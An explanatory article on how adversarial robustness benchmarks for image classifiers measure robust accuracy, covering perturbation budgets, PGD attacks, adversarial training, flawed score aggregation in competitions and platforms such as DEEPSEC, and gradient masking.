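# How adversarial robustness benchmarks evaluate attacks, defences and architectures

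## What does a robust-accuracy score measure?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. A change too small for a person to notice often turns a right answer into a wrong one, and researchers call an input with such a change an adversarial example. A robustness benchmark is a standard test of this weakness, with a fixed set of images and a limit on how far an attacker may alter each one. Robust accuracy is the share of these images that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Benchmarks usually also report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly.

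Clean accuracy and robust accuracy can differ widely. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on handwritten digits in the ordinary way. Its clean accuracy was 99.2%, but a one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Defences have since closed part of the gap. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the scores of 98 defended models for the CIFAR-10 image set and found a mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The most robust model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, which is a count of right answers, because it is a claim about altered images that nobody has tried.

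### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let y be its correct class. The classifier f computes a score for every class c, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced a public leaderboard of defences, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a vector δ for which

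argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y and δ ∈ Δ.

The first condition means that the top-scoring class for the altered image is wrong. The second keeps δ inside Δ, the set of alterations the attacker can make. The altered image must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains that people who propose a defence normally test it with untargeted attacks because a model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one.

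The changes allowed by Δ must be small enough that the altered picture still shows the same thing. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell them apart. The 70% therefore reflected the attack's failure to find this easy option.

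Benchmark designers usually define Δ as the set of perturbations δ whose size, measured by a norm, is at most a perturbation budget ε: Δ = {δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On RobustBench, the budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, and the budget for ImageNet is 4/255 in ℓ∞.

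CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, 10,000 of them for testing, in ten classes such as aeroplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The version of ImageNet used in classifier benchmarks has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range.

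A robust accuracy means little without its norm and ε, because the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow different changes to an image and neither contains the other. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image can move each value by only about 2.3 levels, far less than the eight that the ℓ∞ budget allows. But the same attacker could use the whole ℓ2 budget to shift one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Bunzel regards the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat, and the 20 models on the ℓ2 leaderboard do average a higher robust accuracy, 76.36%, though they are not the same models as those on the ℓ∞ leaderboard.

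The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. The guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it either no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works or any experiment could. A score measures robustness only within these limits. A model may resist every change of up to eight levels per value and still fail when someone rotates the picture, so Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp changes as necessary but not sufficient.

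### Why nobody can compute the score exactly

Robust accuracy is the fraction of test images for which f gives the correct class for every δ in Δ. Checking every δ is infeasible. Even if the attacker could change pixel values only in whole levels, each value in a CIFAR-10 image would have up to 17 settings under the 8/255 budget, and the number of altered versions of a single image could be 3,780 digits long. An exact answer therefore needs a method other than trying them all.

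There is good reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists. Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either active or inactive. Fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network a linear function, and checking whether any allowed input produces a wrong answer becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a program that avoids many of these cases and used it to prove properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 ReLUs and was about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had handled.

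Katz and colleagues also argued that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with a single layer and a single output. Their proof translates a type of logical puzzle known to be hard into a network, so that finding an input with the required output amounts to solving the puzzle. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that the problem remains NP-hard even when the weights and biases can take only three values, one negative, zero and one positive.

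These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be easy to verify, but the networks that people want to test often are not. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran a modern verifier on a seven-layer network with a standard defence. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it proved the network robust on none of the first ten CIFAR-10 images.

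### Bounds from above and from below

Researchers cannot compute the exact value, so they bound it from above and below. An attack searches for a successful δ. If it finds one, running the classifier once on the altered image confirms that the image does not count towards robust accuracy. The share of images on which the attack fails is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no δ in Δ changes the answer for a given image. The share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Interval bound propagation, one way to obtain certificates, starts from the range that each colour value can take under the budget and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer, ending with a range for every class score. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible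 score of every other class, the image is certified. The ranges grow looser as they pass through the layers, so this method can fail to certify an image that has no adversarial example.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 test images. The other ten count as failures because leaving an image unchanged is one of the allowed alterations. An attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of the 90, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. A verifier certifies 40 of the remaining 60, so robust accuracy is at least 40%. It is unknown whether the other 20 have adversarial examples. If a stronger attack breaks 12 of them and a better verifier then certifies five more, the upper bound falls to 48% and the lower bound rises to 45%, even though the model hasn't changed.

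The gap between the bounds depends heavily on how the model was trained. Melis and colleagues compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One was trained to be easier to verify. It classified 36.69% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the verifier certified 35.84%, so the bounds are less than one percentage point apart. The other network, which had the standard defence, classified 41.99% correctly under AutoAttack, but its certified share was roughly zero, an estimate based on the ten images mentioned above. The proven bounds therefore allow its true robust accuracy to be anywhere from roughly zero to 41.99%. Training the first network for verification tightened its bounds but lowered its clean accuracy to 53.69%, compared with 73.55% for the other.

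Certification researchers also use accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what a complete verifier could certify, as in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). Every robust accuracy on RobustBench is an upper bound. Croce and colleagues left lower bounds off the leaderboard because certificates often badly underestimate the robustness of models that were not trained with certification in mind.

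A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust. There may be no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one, and the score alone does not show which is true. As long as an attack stays within the budget, a weak one can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it, so researchers who propose defences benefit from weak attacks whether they mean to or not.

Published papers often overstate robust accuracy. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack. They found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below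 what was claimed. Nearly all the original papers had already tested their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

### Projected gradient descent

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when a model with weights θ does badly on an image x whose correct class is y. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent, changing the image to raise the loss while keeping fixed the weights that ordinary training would change to lower it.

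The attack starts from a random point x₀ inside the allowed set around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each colour value whether raising it would increase or decrease the loss, and how fast. Under an ℓ∞ budget it then moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Finally it projects: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and the image stays within the valid range. In one line,

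xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. Suppose a pixel has a red value of 100 and the budget is eight levels, so that the value may lie between 92 and 108. If it stands at 107, the gradient is positive and the step is two levels, the step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. Under an ℓ2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to unit length, and the projection shortens δ to length ε whenever it has grown too long.

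The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an older attack that takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Mądry and colleagues tried FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) on one defended CIFAR-10 model, with ε set to eight pixel levels. Accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Repeating the attack from several random starting points also makes it stronger, because only one attempt per image has to succeed. On their defended model for handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and twenty starts.

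Mądry and colleagues thought that longer searches would eventually stop lowering the score. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points for five images from each of two datasets, and the runs ended at many different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. Croce and Hein somewhat weakened this conjecture by finding that PGD can overestimate robustness considerably because of its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Both arguments also assume useful gradients, but some models have gradient masking, which means that their gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

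### Adversarial training

The same search also serves as a defence. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that an attack generates as training goes along. Mądry and colleagues put it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the allowed alteration to each image that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average loss low even on these altered images. In each round, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the training images with the altered ones and updates the weights to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Real networks meet neither condition, but the loss on adversarial examples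 still fell steadily in the experiments.

If training solved the inner problem exactly and the loss was small on every image, no allowed attack could succeed on those images. PGD finds a high loss but not necessarily the highest, so training reduces only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The quality of the defence therefore depends on the quality of the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the networks adapted to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered, because small networks trained with PGD sometimes learned nothing and predicted the same class for every image.

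When Croce and colleagues set up their leaderboard, the best entries were still variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra training data. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, however. Bunzel was able to match 41 CIFAR-10 models defended under the ℓ∞ budget with ordinarily trained models of exactly the same architecture, and the defended models' clean accuracy was 7.92 percentage points lower on average.

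### White-box and black-box access

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that it needs full access to the model's weights, which it uses to compute gradients. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, for instance by submitting many slightly different images and keeping the changes that lower the score of the correct class. The attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box attacks, where the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, and no-box attacks, where the attacker has neither knowledge of the model nor direct access to it.

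Attacks differ greatly in strength. The defended CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD, 64.2% against examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% against examples made on a copy without adversarial training. The last figure is barely below the model's accuracy on clean images, so a test using only those examples would have made the model look almost immune to attack.

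Robust accuracy does not depend on what the attacker knows, because its definition covers every δ in Δ, including those that a given attacker would never find. Greater access to the model can bring the upper bound closer to the true value, which is one reason white-box testing is the norm. Another is that a defence that relies on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Black-box attacks are still useful for checking white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so when a black-box attack breaks many images that survived the white-box attack, the most likely explanation is that the white-box attack was failing.

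## Is a benchmark testing the attack, the defence or the architecture?

Running several attacks on several models produces a table with a row for each attack and a column for each model. Each cell is one model's accuracy under one attack, so a high value may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) includes a table of this kind for CIFAR-10, with eleven attacks and eight models under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The extract below gives accuracy in per cent for five of the attacks and five of the models. Its last two rows summarise the five above them.

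| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Convex | RSE | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21.6 | 56.0 | 36.6 | 29.0 | 56.0 |
| BIM | 0.0 | 48.3 | 34.3 | 23.5 | 12.2 |
| BIM, transferred | 70.3 | 70.2 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 71.4 |
| NES | 0.0 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 79.7 | 12.1 |
| NATTACK | 0.0 | 48.6 | 33.1 | 48.6 | 2.4 |
| *Average* | 18.4 | 57.7 | 40.9 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| *Lowest* | 0.0 | 48.3 | 33.1 | 23.5 | 2.4 |

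BIM, the basic iterative method, works like PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point. In the transferred version, the attacker creates the altered images using a different model. NES and NATTACK are black-box attacks that use the model's output scores. NES estimates the gradient from many slightly altered copies of the image, and NATTACK learns a distribution around the image whose samples are likely to fool the model. Among the defences, Convex is a training method that also provides certificates, RSE injects random noise into the network and averages the predictions, and ADP is an ensemble of networks trained to give diverse predictions.

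ADP and adversarial training both score 56.0% under FGSM, but under NATTACK ADP falls to 2.4% and adversarial training to 48.6%. The two defences would look equally robust if FGSM were the only attack.

The ranking of the attacks also changes from model to model. BIM is stronger than NATTACK on RSE but weaker on ADP. Dong and colleagues think that RSE's random predictions make NES's gradient estimates useless. BIM has access to the real gradient, which they averaged over the noise. On ADP, the black-box NATTACK beats the white-box BIM, which suggests that BIM's gradient search was failing there.

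### Three ways to use the table

A defence evaluation measures how robust one model is. It uses a single column of results and takes the worst outcome over all the attacks for each image, because a defence has failed on an image if any allowed alteration fools the model. The attacks can use different amounts of compute, because an extra attack, however slow, can only bring the upper bound on robust accuracy closer to its true value.

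An attack evaluation compares methods of finding adversarial examples. It should test every attack on the same models and with the same computing budget, since a mediocre attack can win by taking more steps or starting from more random points. The attacks in the table above did not have equal budgets. NES and NATTACK could query the model up to 20,000 times per image, and there is no simple way to convert those queries into BIM steps. NATTACK's win over BIM on ADP is good evidence that ADP is weak, but it does not show that NATTACK is the better attack when both have the same computing budget.

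In an architecture evaluation, the columns should differ only in network design, with the same training recipe, data and attack throughout. Dong and colleagues used public pre-trained models, so both the network and its training change from one column to the next. Adversarial training beats Convex in every row, but the table cannot show how much of that lead comes from the network. Studies of architecture therefore usually need models trained for the purpose.

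### Combining several attacks into one score

Suppose a benchmark has four images and three attacks, each of which breaks a different image.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | right | right | right | 75% |
| Attack B | right | wrong | right | right | 75% |
| Attack C | right | right | wrong | right | 75% |
| Worst case for each image | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 25% |

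Each attack alone leaves the model with 75% robust accuracy, so the average and the lowest single-attack result are both 75%. But someone who runs all three attacks and keeps whichever altered image works will fool the model on three images out of four, so its robust accuracy is at most 25%.

In symbols, let s(a, m, i) be 1 if model m classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. With N images, a cell of the table is

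Acc(a, m) = (1/N) Σᵢ s(a, m, i),

and the per-image worst case is

R(m) = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ s(a, m, i).

Because the minimum is taken before the average over images, R(m) is never higher than the lowest cell in the column, which is never higher than the column's average.

The cells alone do not determine R(m). If all three attacks had broken the same image, each cell would still be 75%, but the worst case, R(m), would also be 75%. R(m) is at most the lowest cell and at least 1 − Σₐ(1 − Acc(a, m)), or zero if that is negative. To get the exact figure, a benchmark has to record the result of each attack on every image, or run the attacks in turn, each on the images that no earlier attack has broken.

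Averaging over attacks makes a defence look stronger than it is because every failed attack raises the average. Adding a fourth attack that leaves all four images in the example correctly classified would raise the average from 75% to 81.25%, but R(m) would stay at 25%. In the CIFAR-10 table, the undefended model averages 18.4% although three of the five attacks succeed on every image, and most of that average comes from the transferred attack. Ranking defences by their average instead of their lowest result can also reverse their order. RSE is ahead of Convex on average, 48.2% to 40.9%, but its lowest result is 23.5% against 33.1% for Convex. The same reversal appears across all eleven attacks.

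### Competitions between attackers and defenders

The NIPS 2017 competition, which Google Brain organised for a leading machine-learning conference, is the best-known case of scoring by averages. One aim was to have independent teams attack each defence, instead of leaving its proposers to test it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the final round received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, all submitted as programs. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret images similar to those in ImageNet, then ran every defence on every altered image. An attack had to work on defences it could neither inspect nor query.

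A defence's score was its average accuracy over all images and all attacks that ran without errors. The winner scored 95.3%, but the most effective attack against it reduced its accuracy to 11.8%. Judging by the raw scores, 145 attacks counted, so leaving this one out would have raised the winner's score only to about 95.9%. The defence with the best worst-case result kept 53.6% accuracy against its most effective attack and finished 24th.

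Kurakin and colleagues published these worst-case scores after the competition but did not use them for the ranking. Each score is the lowest cell in its column, so taking the strongest attack for each image would give the same score or a lower one. The pool of attacks also included targeted attacks, which were much weaker and raised the averages further. The averages also mixed four perturbation budgets, because the organisers drew the limit for each batch of 100 images at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255.

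The average has some merit under these rules. An attacker who cannot query the defence cannot check which of several altered images works, so the per-image worst case overstates what any one team could have achieved. The average estimates how well a defence survives an attack picked at random from the entries, but it is still a poor guide to security because attackers do not pick their methods at random. The competition also could not show how a secret defence would fare against an attacker who had its weights. The winning defence used a second network to remove adversarial noise before classification. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences based on such preprocessing can be effective in the black-box case but have failed against white-box attackers who know about them.

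The attack tracks came closer to a fair comparison because all the attacks faced the same defences, and each had at most 500 seconds per batch of 100 images. Averaging is also easier to justify here, since an attacker who does not know the defence wants a method that works on many models. The best untargeted attack fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, and the runner-up 77.7%. But when each attack faced the defence that resisted it best, the winner succeeded 13.6% of the time and the runner-up 34.1%.

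An attack's average success rate also depends on which defences it is tested against. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports results for the winning attack on only the top three defences and three baselines. Across these six models, the winning attack's average success rate was 66.4%, and a newer attack's was 73.0%.

The defences did not all face the same conditions either. One baseline, a model from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), was released publicly after the first round. Other teams could then compute its gradients, and the winning untargeted attack was built on a set of models that included it. The baseline's average accuracy was 77.3%, and its worst-case score was 1.9%. Attackers' knowledge of the model may explain part of the gap between it and the secret entries. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues,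 describes a follow-up competition that let attackers observe each model's final decision, so they could adapt to the model they were attacking.

### Ranking attacks on one fixed model

Mądry's group gave attackers no choice of model. In 2017 it trained one robust network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and another for CIFAR-10, and invited outsiders to lower the networks' accuracy. For the *MNIST challenge* (2017), the group released the architecture and training code but kept the weights secret at first, so attackers had to build their examples on other networks. It also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file so that anyone could later check that the model hadn't changed. In October 2017 it released the weights and then opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks.

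Each participant submitted an altered copy of the 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack that left the model with the lowest accuracy ranked first. On the white-box leaderboard, one run of PGD with 100 steps left the model with 92.52% accuracy. Repeating the attack from 50 random starts lowered this by 2.9 percentage points, to 89.62%. Almost four years of new methods lowered it by another 1.6 points, to 88.00% for the best entry, from August 2021.

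These figures show why an attack evaluation must fix the amount of computation allowed. The organisers could check that a file of images respected the limit, but they could not tell from the file how long the search had taken. One entry merged the results of the same attack run under several settings, which amounts to taking the worst case for each image. The five best entries are within 0.25 points of one another, which is too close to show which method is best without knowing how much computation each used.

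The challenge worked well as a defence evaluation of a single network because the weights were public, many people tried to break the model, and every submission could be checked. The network's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 88.00%, and combining all the submissions image by image might lower that bound.

The same attacks may rank in a different order on another network. On the secret MNIST model, PGD examples built on an ordinarily trained network were more effective than those built on an adversarially trained one, leaving accuracy at 96.81% rather than 97.79%. The *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) found the opposite with FGSM, where examples built on the adversarially trained network left accuracy at 67.25%, compared with 85.23% for those built on the ordinary one.

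### Faulty cells

In all these examples, the table entries are at least accurate records of what the attacks did. The entries were unreliable in DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2019 to compare many attacks and defences through a common interface. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, Carlini (2019) found errors in how DEEPSEC produced its numbers and in how it combined them.

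DEEPSEC built its altered images on an undefended model and replayed them on the defended ones. Ling and colleagues called this a white-box evaluation, but Carlini points out that a white-box attack must run on the defence itself. DEEPSEC therefore measured how well attacks transfer from an undefended model. Dong and colleagues' results show how much this can matter, although their transferred images were built on another defended model. BIM leaves ADP with 71.4% accuracy when the images are transferred and 12.2% when it attacks ADP directly.

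DEEPSEC then averaged its results over attacks from different threat models. According to Carlini, a reported robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time if they first pick a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time and ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels, 5% of the time) and then pick a random attack for that norm. No real attacker would do this. Many of the defences had also claimed robustness only for one norm and budget, so part of their score came from tests they were never meant to pass.

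A benchmark can still measure robustness to several kinds of change, provided that it reports worst-case performance as well as the average. MultiRobustBench, a later benchmark, tests models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths and has separate leaderboards for average and worst-case performance.

Some of DEEPSEC's budgets were also too large to be meaningful. On CIFAR-10 it allowed ℓ∞ changes of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual limit. Elsewhere it allowed changes of up to 0.6, more than enough to turn every image solid grey. In one test on handwritten digits, attacks did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. A correct attack cannot do worse with a larger budget, because every change allowed under the smaller one is still available.

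DEEPSEC's comparison between attacks had a different fault, which was that it calculated each attack's success rate on a different set of images. It replayed against the defended models only those images that had fooled the undefended model, 134 out of 1,000 for the one-step attack LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC, its much stronger iterative version. DEEPSEC reported that LLC succeeded 39% of the time against an adversarially trained model and ILLC only 16.3%, but LLC fooled that model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

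Several of DEEPSEC's programs also contained errors. DEEPSEC reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on handwritten digits, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Running DEEPSEC's code 16 times produced a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, large enough to make many of the reported differences meaningless.

DEEPSEC implemented PGD adversarial training with clean images mixed into the training data, a small network where the method needs a large one, and 20 passes through the data instead of 83. This version performed worse than an older and weaker form of adversarial training, which contradicts earlier results. The smaller network or the shorter training may have caused the poor result, but readers would attribute it to the defence. Carlini concludes that DEEPSEC's main results are usable only as evidence about how well adversarial examples transfer.

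### Leaving the attack to outsiders

RobustML avoided running unsuitable attacks by relying on other people to supply the attacks. It is a public list of white-box defences with open code. Each entry gives the threat model, the clean accuracy and the robustness that the defence's inventors claim, and anyone can submit an independent analysis. An outsider can study how a particular defence works and design an attack for it, whereas a fixed set of attacks is not tailored to each defence.

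One successful analysis is enough to refute a claim, so a claim may stand only because nobody has tried to refute it. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the list gives claimed accuracies of 46% for adversarial training, 70% for PixelDefend and 79% for thermometer encoding. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence's inventors ran their own tests with different attacks. The list also includes defensive distillation, with a claim that attackers succeed only 0.45% of the time. Dong and colleagues mention that a stronger attack later made this defence ineffective.

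Other RobustML entries are hard to compare even if every claim is true, because they use different datasets and budgets, and some count accuracy only over images that the underlying model classified correctly. RobustML was therefore better suited to checking individual claims than to measuring progress across the field. Croce and colleagues later designed RobustBench around a standard attack that runs on every model, and restricted which models may enter.

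### Curves instead of single scores

Dong and colleagues kept the full table of attacks and models but objected to reducing each cell to one number. They tested 16 models, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, with 15 attack methods, and drew two kinds of curve for each pairing. One shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. For attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, they only had to count how many perturbations fit within each budget. For attacks with a fixed budget, they ran a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds.

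The curves show that the ranking of two defences can depend on the perturbation budget ε. Under white-box attacks, TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, is more accurate than the standard version at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. Dong and colleagues therefore advise against declaring one defence better than another based on a single setting. The advice is sound, but this example is weaker than it looks because 0.15 is almost five times the usual budget of 8/255 and larger than the 0.1 that Carlini had already criticised in DEEPSEC. At 8/255, TRADES is more accurate under all eleven attacks.

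The other kind of curve shows accuracy against the number of steps or queries that the attack uses. It suits attack evaluation because it shows what each method achieves with more steps or queries, although a step of one attack may take more computation than a step of another. The curve is harder to interpret for defences. Dong and colleagues call a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 steps more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after ten. The first model takes more work to attack, but both have a robust accuracy of zero.

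Dong and colleagues also tested defences against threat models they were not designed for. In the CIFAR-10 table, for example, Convex was trained for a budget of 2/255 and RSE for ℓ2 changes, so their low scores at 8/255 in ℓ∞ do not refute their inventors' claims. Carlini had asked benchmark designers to state such mismatches openly, and Dong and colleagues do so by listing the intended threat model beside each defence.

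*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a follow-up, keeps the curves and adds tests on natural changes in the images. Each of Dong and colleagues' curves still describes one attack on one model. At any given budget, a model's accuracy in the per-image worst case can be lower than on any of its curves, just as it can be lower than the lowest cell in a column.

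## Why do ordinary attacks fail, and how does AutoAttack repair them?

The worst result over several attacks is only as reliable as the attacks. If they all follow the gradient of the same loss, a single defect in that gradient can make them all fail, and the model will look robust. Attacks can fail because of their settings, such as step size, because of the model, or because of the limited precision of the computer that runs it. AutoAttack combines four attacks that rarely all fail on the same model.

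### Step size and number of steps

PGD moves each colour value by a fixed step, and whoever runs it must choose the step size and the number of steps. If the step is too small, the search ends before it has gone far. Twenty steps of ε/100, for example, can move a value by only a fifth of the budget. If the step is too large, the search overshoots. A step of 2ε can carry a value from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the values jump between the two limits and never settle in between.

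No single PGD step size works best on every model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five random starts on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. On one CIFAR-10 model, a step of ε/10 reduced accuracy to 17.04%, while a step of 2ε reduced it to 4.39%. The smaller step worked better on another model, reducing accuracy to 1.89%, compared with 9.67% for the larger step. Testing the first model with only the smaller step would have overstated its robustness almost fourfold.

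Running PGD for longer does not reliably fix a bad step size. Croce and Hein also ran 1,000 steps of PGD, with seven step sizes, on four well-known defended models. The loss usually levelled off early, below the value their own attack reached. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that an attack was strong enough. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked a small network for clothing images and took the flat loss curve as a sign that 20 steps were enough. The curve suggests that more steps of the same kind would gain little, but a different step size or loss function might still find more adversarial examples.

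### Gradient masking

Better settings help little when the gradient is useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design causes gradient masking. They called this effect obfuscated gradients and found three causes.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains an operation with sudden jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code is the same for 0.69, so the slope there is zero, and it jumps just above 0.7. A network that combined this encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), under an attack that the defence's inventors built for encoded inputs. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when computing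 gradients, a technique they named BPDA, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust. Athalye's team attributed this to the network having trained against a weak attack, which left it unable to withstand a stronger one.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness when they classify an image. Stochastic activation pruning switches off random units in the network on every run, so a gradient computed on one run may be a poor guide to the next. Its inventors had tested it with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), averaging the gradient over ten runs at each step, and reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget of 0.031.

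Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations. The chain's gradient is a product with one factor for each stage. A hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a hundred factors of 2 to about 10³⁰. Gradients this small or large are of little use to an attacker. PixelDefend has such a chain because it uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. Its inventors claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinarily trained classifier, and had dismissed an attack on the whole chain as impractical. Athalye and colleagues carried out that attack with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9%.

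These examples come from a survey of ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, always within the original paper's threat model. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others. The 55% was Defense-GAN's accuracy on handwritten digits. One of the seven papers had proposed its method for detecting adversarial examples, not as a defence. The remaining two of the nine used forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what it claimed.

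They also list signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate.

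Several results in earlier benchmarks fit this list, such as NATTACK beating BIM on the ADP defence, or the DEEPSEC attacks that did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. The thermometer paper also reported that images made on another adversarially trained model reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. However, a model can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs.

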